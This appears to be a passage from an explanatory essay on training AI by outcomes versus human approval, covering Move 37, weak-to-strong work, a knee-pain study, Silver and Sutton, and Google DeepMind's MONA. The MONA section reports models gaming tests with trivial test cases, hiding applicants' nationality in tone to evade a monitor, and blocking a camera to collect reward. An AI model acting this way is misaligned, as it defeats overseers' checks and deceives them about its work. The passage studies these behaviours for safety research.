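In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict. Human judges' mistakes may be much easier to copy, because language models train on an enormous amount of human writing and may encode what people typically get wrong. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiments and the problem they want to solve. They add that their students had already trained on text in which people do the kinds of task tested well, and nobody could supply such text for abilities that no human has.

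Theoretical work has since supported this explanation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount their predictions differ. If the teacher's error is 10 and the predictions differ by 4 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 6. A student that copied its teacher exactly would not improve on it. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the paper finds that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and the way the student trains. It recommends using a teacher whose stated confidence matches its accuracy and warns against training the student for too long.

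Experts may also judge easy cases well and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct answers. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct verdicts on the cases experts can judge may therefore not be enough to teach a system to handle harder ones.

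None of these experiments trained a policy against the resulting reward models, so they don't show whether the improvement would survive over-optimisation.

### Waiting to see what happens

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that "Move 37" was brilliant. A policy trained on those players' verdicts on each move would have learned to avoid it. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward depended on who won the game.

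David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton generalise from cases like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing what it leads to. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate, so the rater's understanding limits its performance. They want rewards to come from the consequences of the system's actions.

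These rewards can still come from people. Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert who predicts from a recipe that a cake will be good from someone who eats the cake and reports that it was. The eater may know nothing about baking but has information the expert lacked.

A study of knee pain shows how useful such reports can be. Doctors use a standard scale to grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale may miss damage that the X-ray shows.

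In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays, rather than the grades a specialist would give. Its predictions accounted for several times as much of the racial difference in pain as the specialists' grades did. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have taught it to use that information, however many grades it received.

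The patients were reporting their own pain, which the specialists could only infer. They weren't better than the specialists at reading X-rays, and most had no training in it. Different patients surely used the pain scale differently, but a network can average out these differences. The study doesn't show that specialists should abandon their scale, because a patient's pain may not be the best guide to how a disease will progress. The researchers would also need a separate trial to find out whether treating people according to the network's predictions helps them.

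### What the results leave open

Training on results requires somebody to decide which results count. In Go the rules settle this, but in most of life they don't. Silver and Sutton suggest that if a user wants to get fitter, a system could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust how it weights them according to how satisfied the user is.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that future systems may learn mostly from experience, but he strongly disagrees that developers already know, at least in outline, how to make such systems follow people's commands or care about their welfare.

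The step counter in the fitness example will also record steps if somebody straps it to a dog, so the system can earn its reward without making the user fitter. A system that is good at finding unexpected routes to a reward, as AlphaGo was, will also be good at finding routes like this one. The user can object and the developer can change the reward, but the objection is a verdict, so the system again depends on what a person notices and understands. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the system can also gain by making the user feel satisfied without improving their fitness.

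A system rewarded for its results can therefore learn to do things whose value its judges don't see, but the judges may not be able to tell whether what it has found is brilliant or harmful.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, draw the opposite conclusion from Move 37. In their method, an overseer judges each action before its consequences are known, and the system never trains on those consequences. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what counts towards the reward for a step:

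- ordinary method: the step's own reward + the rewards of all later steps
- MONA: the step's own reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It has no incentive to take a strange first step to make a later reward possible.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In each, they gave both methods the same feedback, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

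In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Another language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole task. Under the ordinary method, the first model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then a program that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

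In the second, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to approve the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under the ordinary method, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then used the tone to make its decision. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

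In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still used tone, so the monitor wasn't the reason it hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third setting was a simple grid in which a program had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. A program that counted rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, but a program that looked only one step ahead and relied on approval did not. Even quite inaccurate approval could produce good behaviour, though the program then had to count rewards a few more steps ahead.

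The method depends on the overseer not knowing the results. The researchers also tried basing approval in the loan task on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The hidden messages came back, because a rewrite that carried the nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. They warn that asking a prediction market to forecast the reward could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden message and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the reward would come from cheating.

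Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to learn Move 37, because nobody would have approved the move. They don't think this limits the system to what the overseer could do alone, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced. But the system can't learn a plan if nobody can see its merit until it has worked.

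MONA also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected answers into a program. As with any training on verdicts, the system still has an incentive to win undeserved approval, so the researchers advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

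Choosing between results and approval therefore depends on which is easier to trust. Winning a game of Go is exactly what the developers wanted, while experts' opinions of a move are only a guide to winning. In the loan task, the recorded decisions rewarded something the developers had forbidden, so a judge who ignored those decisions was the better guide. A patient's report of pain falls between these cases. It is good evidence about the patient's knee, but a system rewarded for reducing reported pain might learn to recommend stronger painkillers than a doctor would approve.

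### Verdicts on machine-written mathematics

A program can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but not whether it matters. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such a proof could contain errors.

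Lean can verify a proof even if no mathematician finds the argument natural or could have thought of it. A policy trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs could, in principle, learn the equivalent of Move 37. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. But checking a few-line statement is usually far easier than checking a hundred-page proof.

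Lean can't be used to judge which of the 722 results are worth having. It accepts a proof of a trivial fact as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, so a policy rewarded only for accepted proofs could keep earning reward by proving trivial facts. A developer could instead reward it for solving problems that mathematicians have already posed, which relies on their earlier verdicts about what matters. New questions would need new verdicts, and a mathematician may learn only years later whether a result opened up a field. These verdicts therefore largely lack the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

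Citations would eventually provide another signal, but they partly measure popularity, and they depend on someone having read the work. At one manuscript a day, a mathematician would need almost two years to read all 722, so someone has to decide which to read first. If a reward model trained on mathematicians' past choices sets the order, it may rank an important result too low because it is of a kind they have never learned to value.
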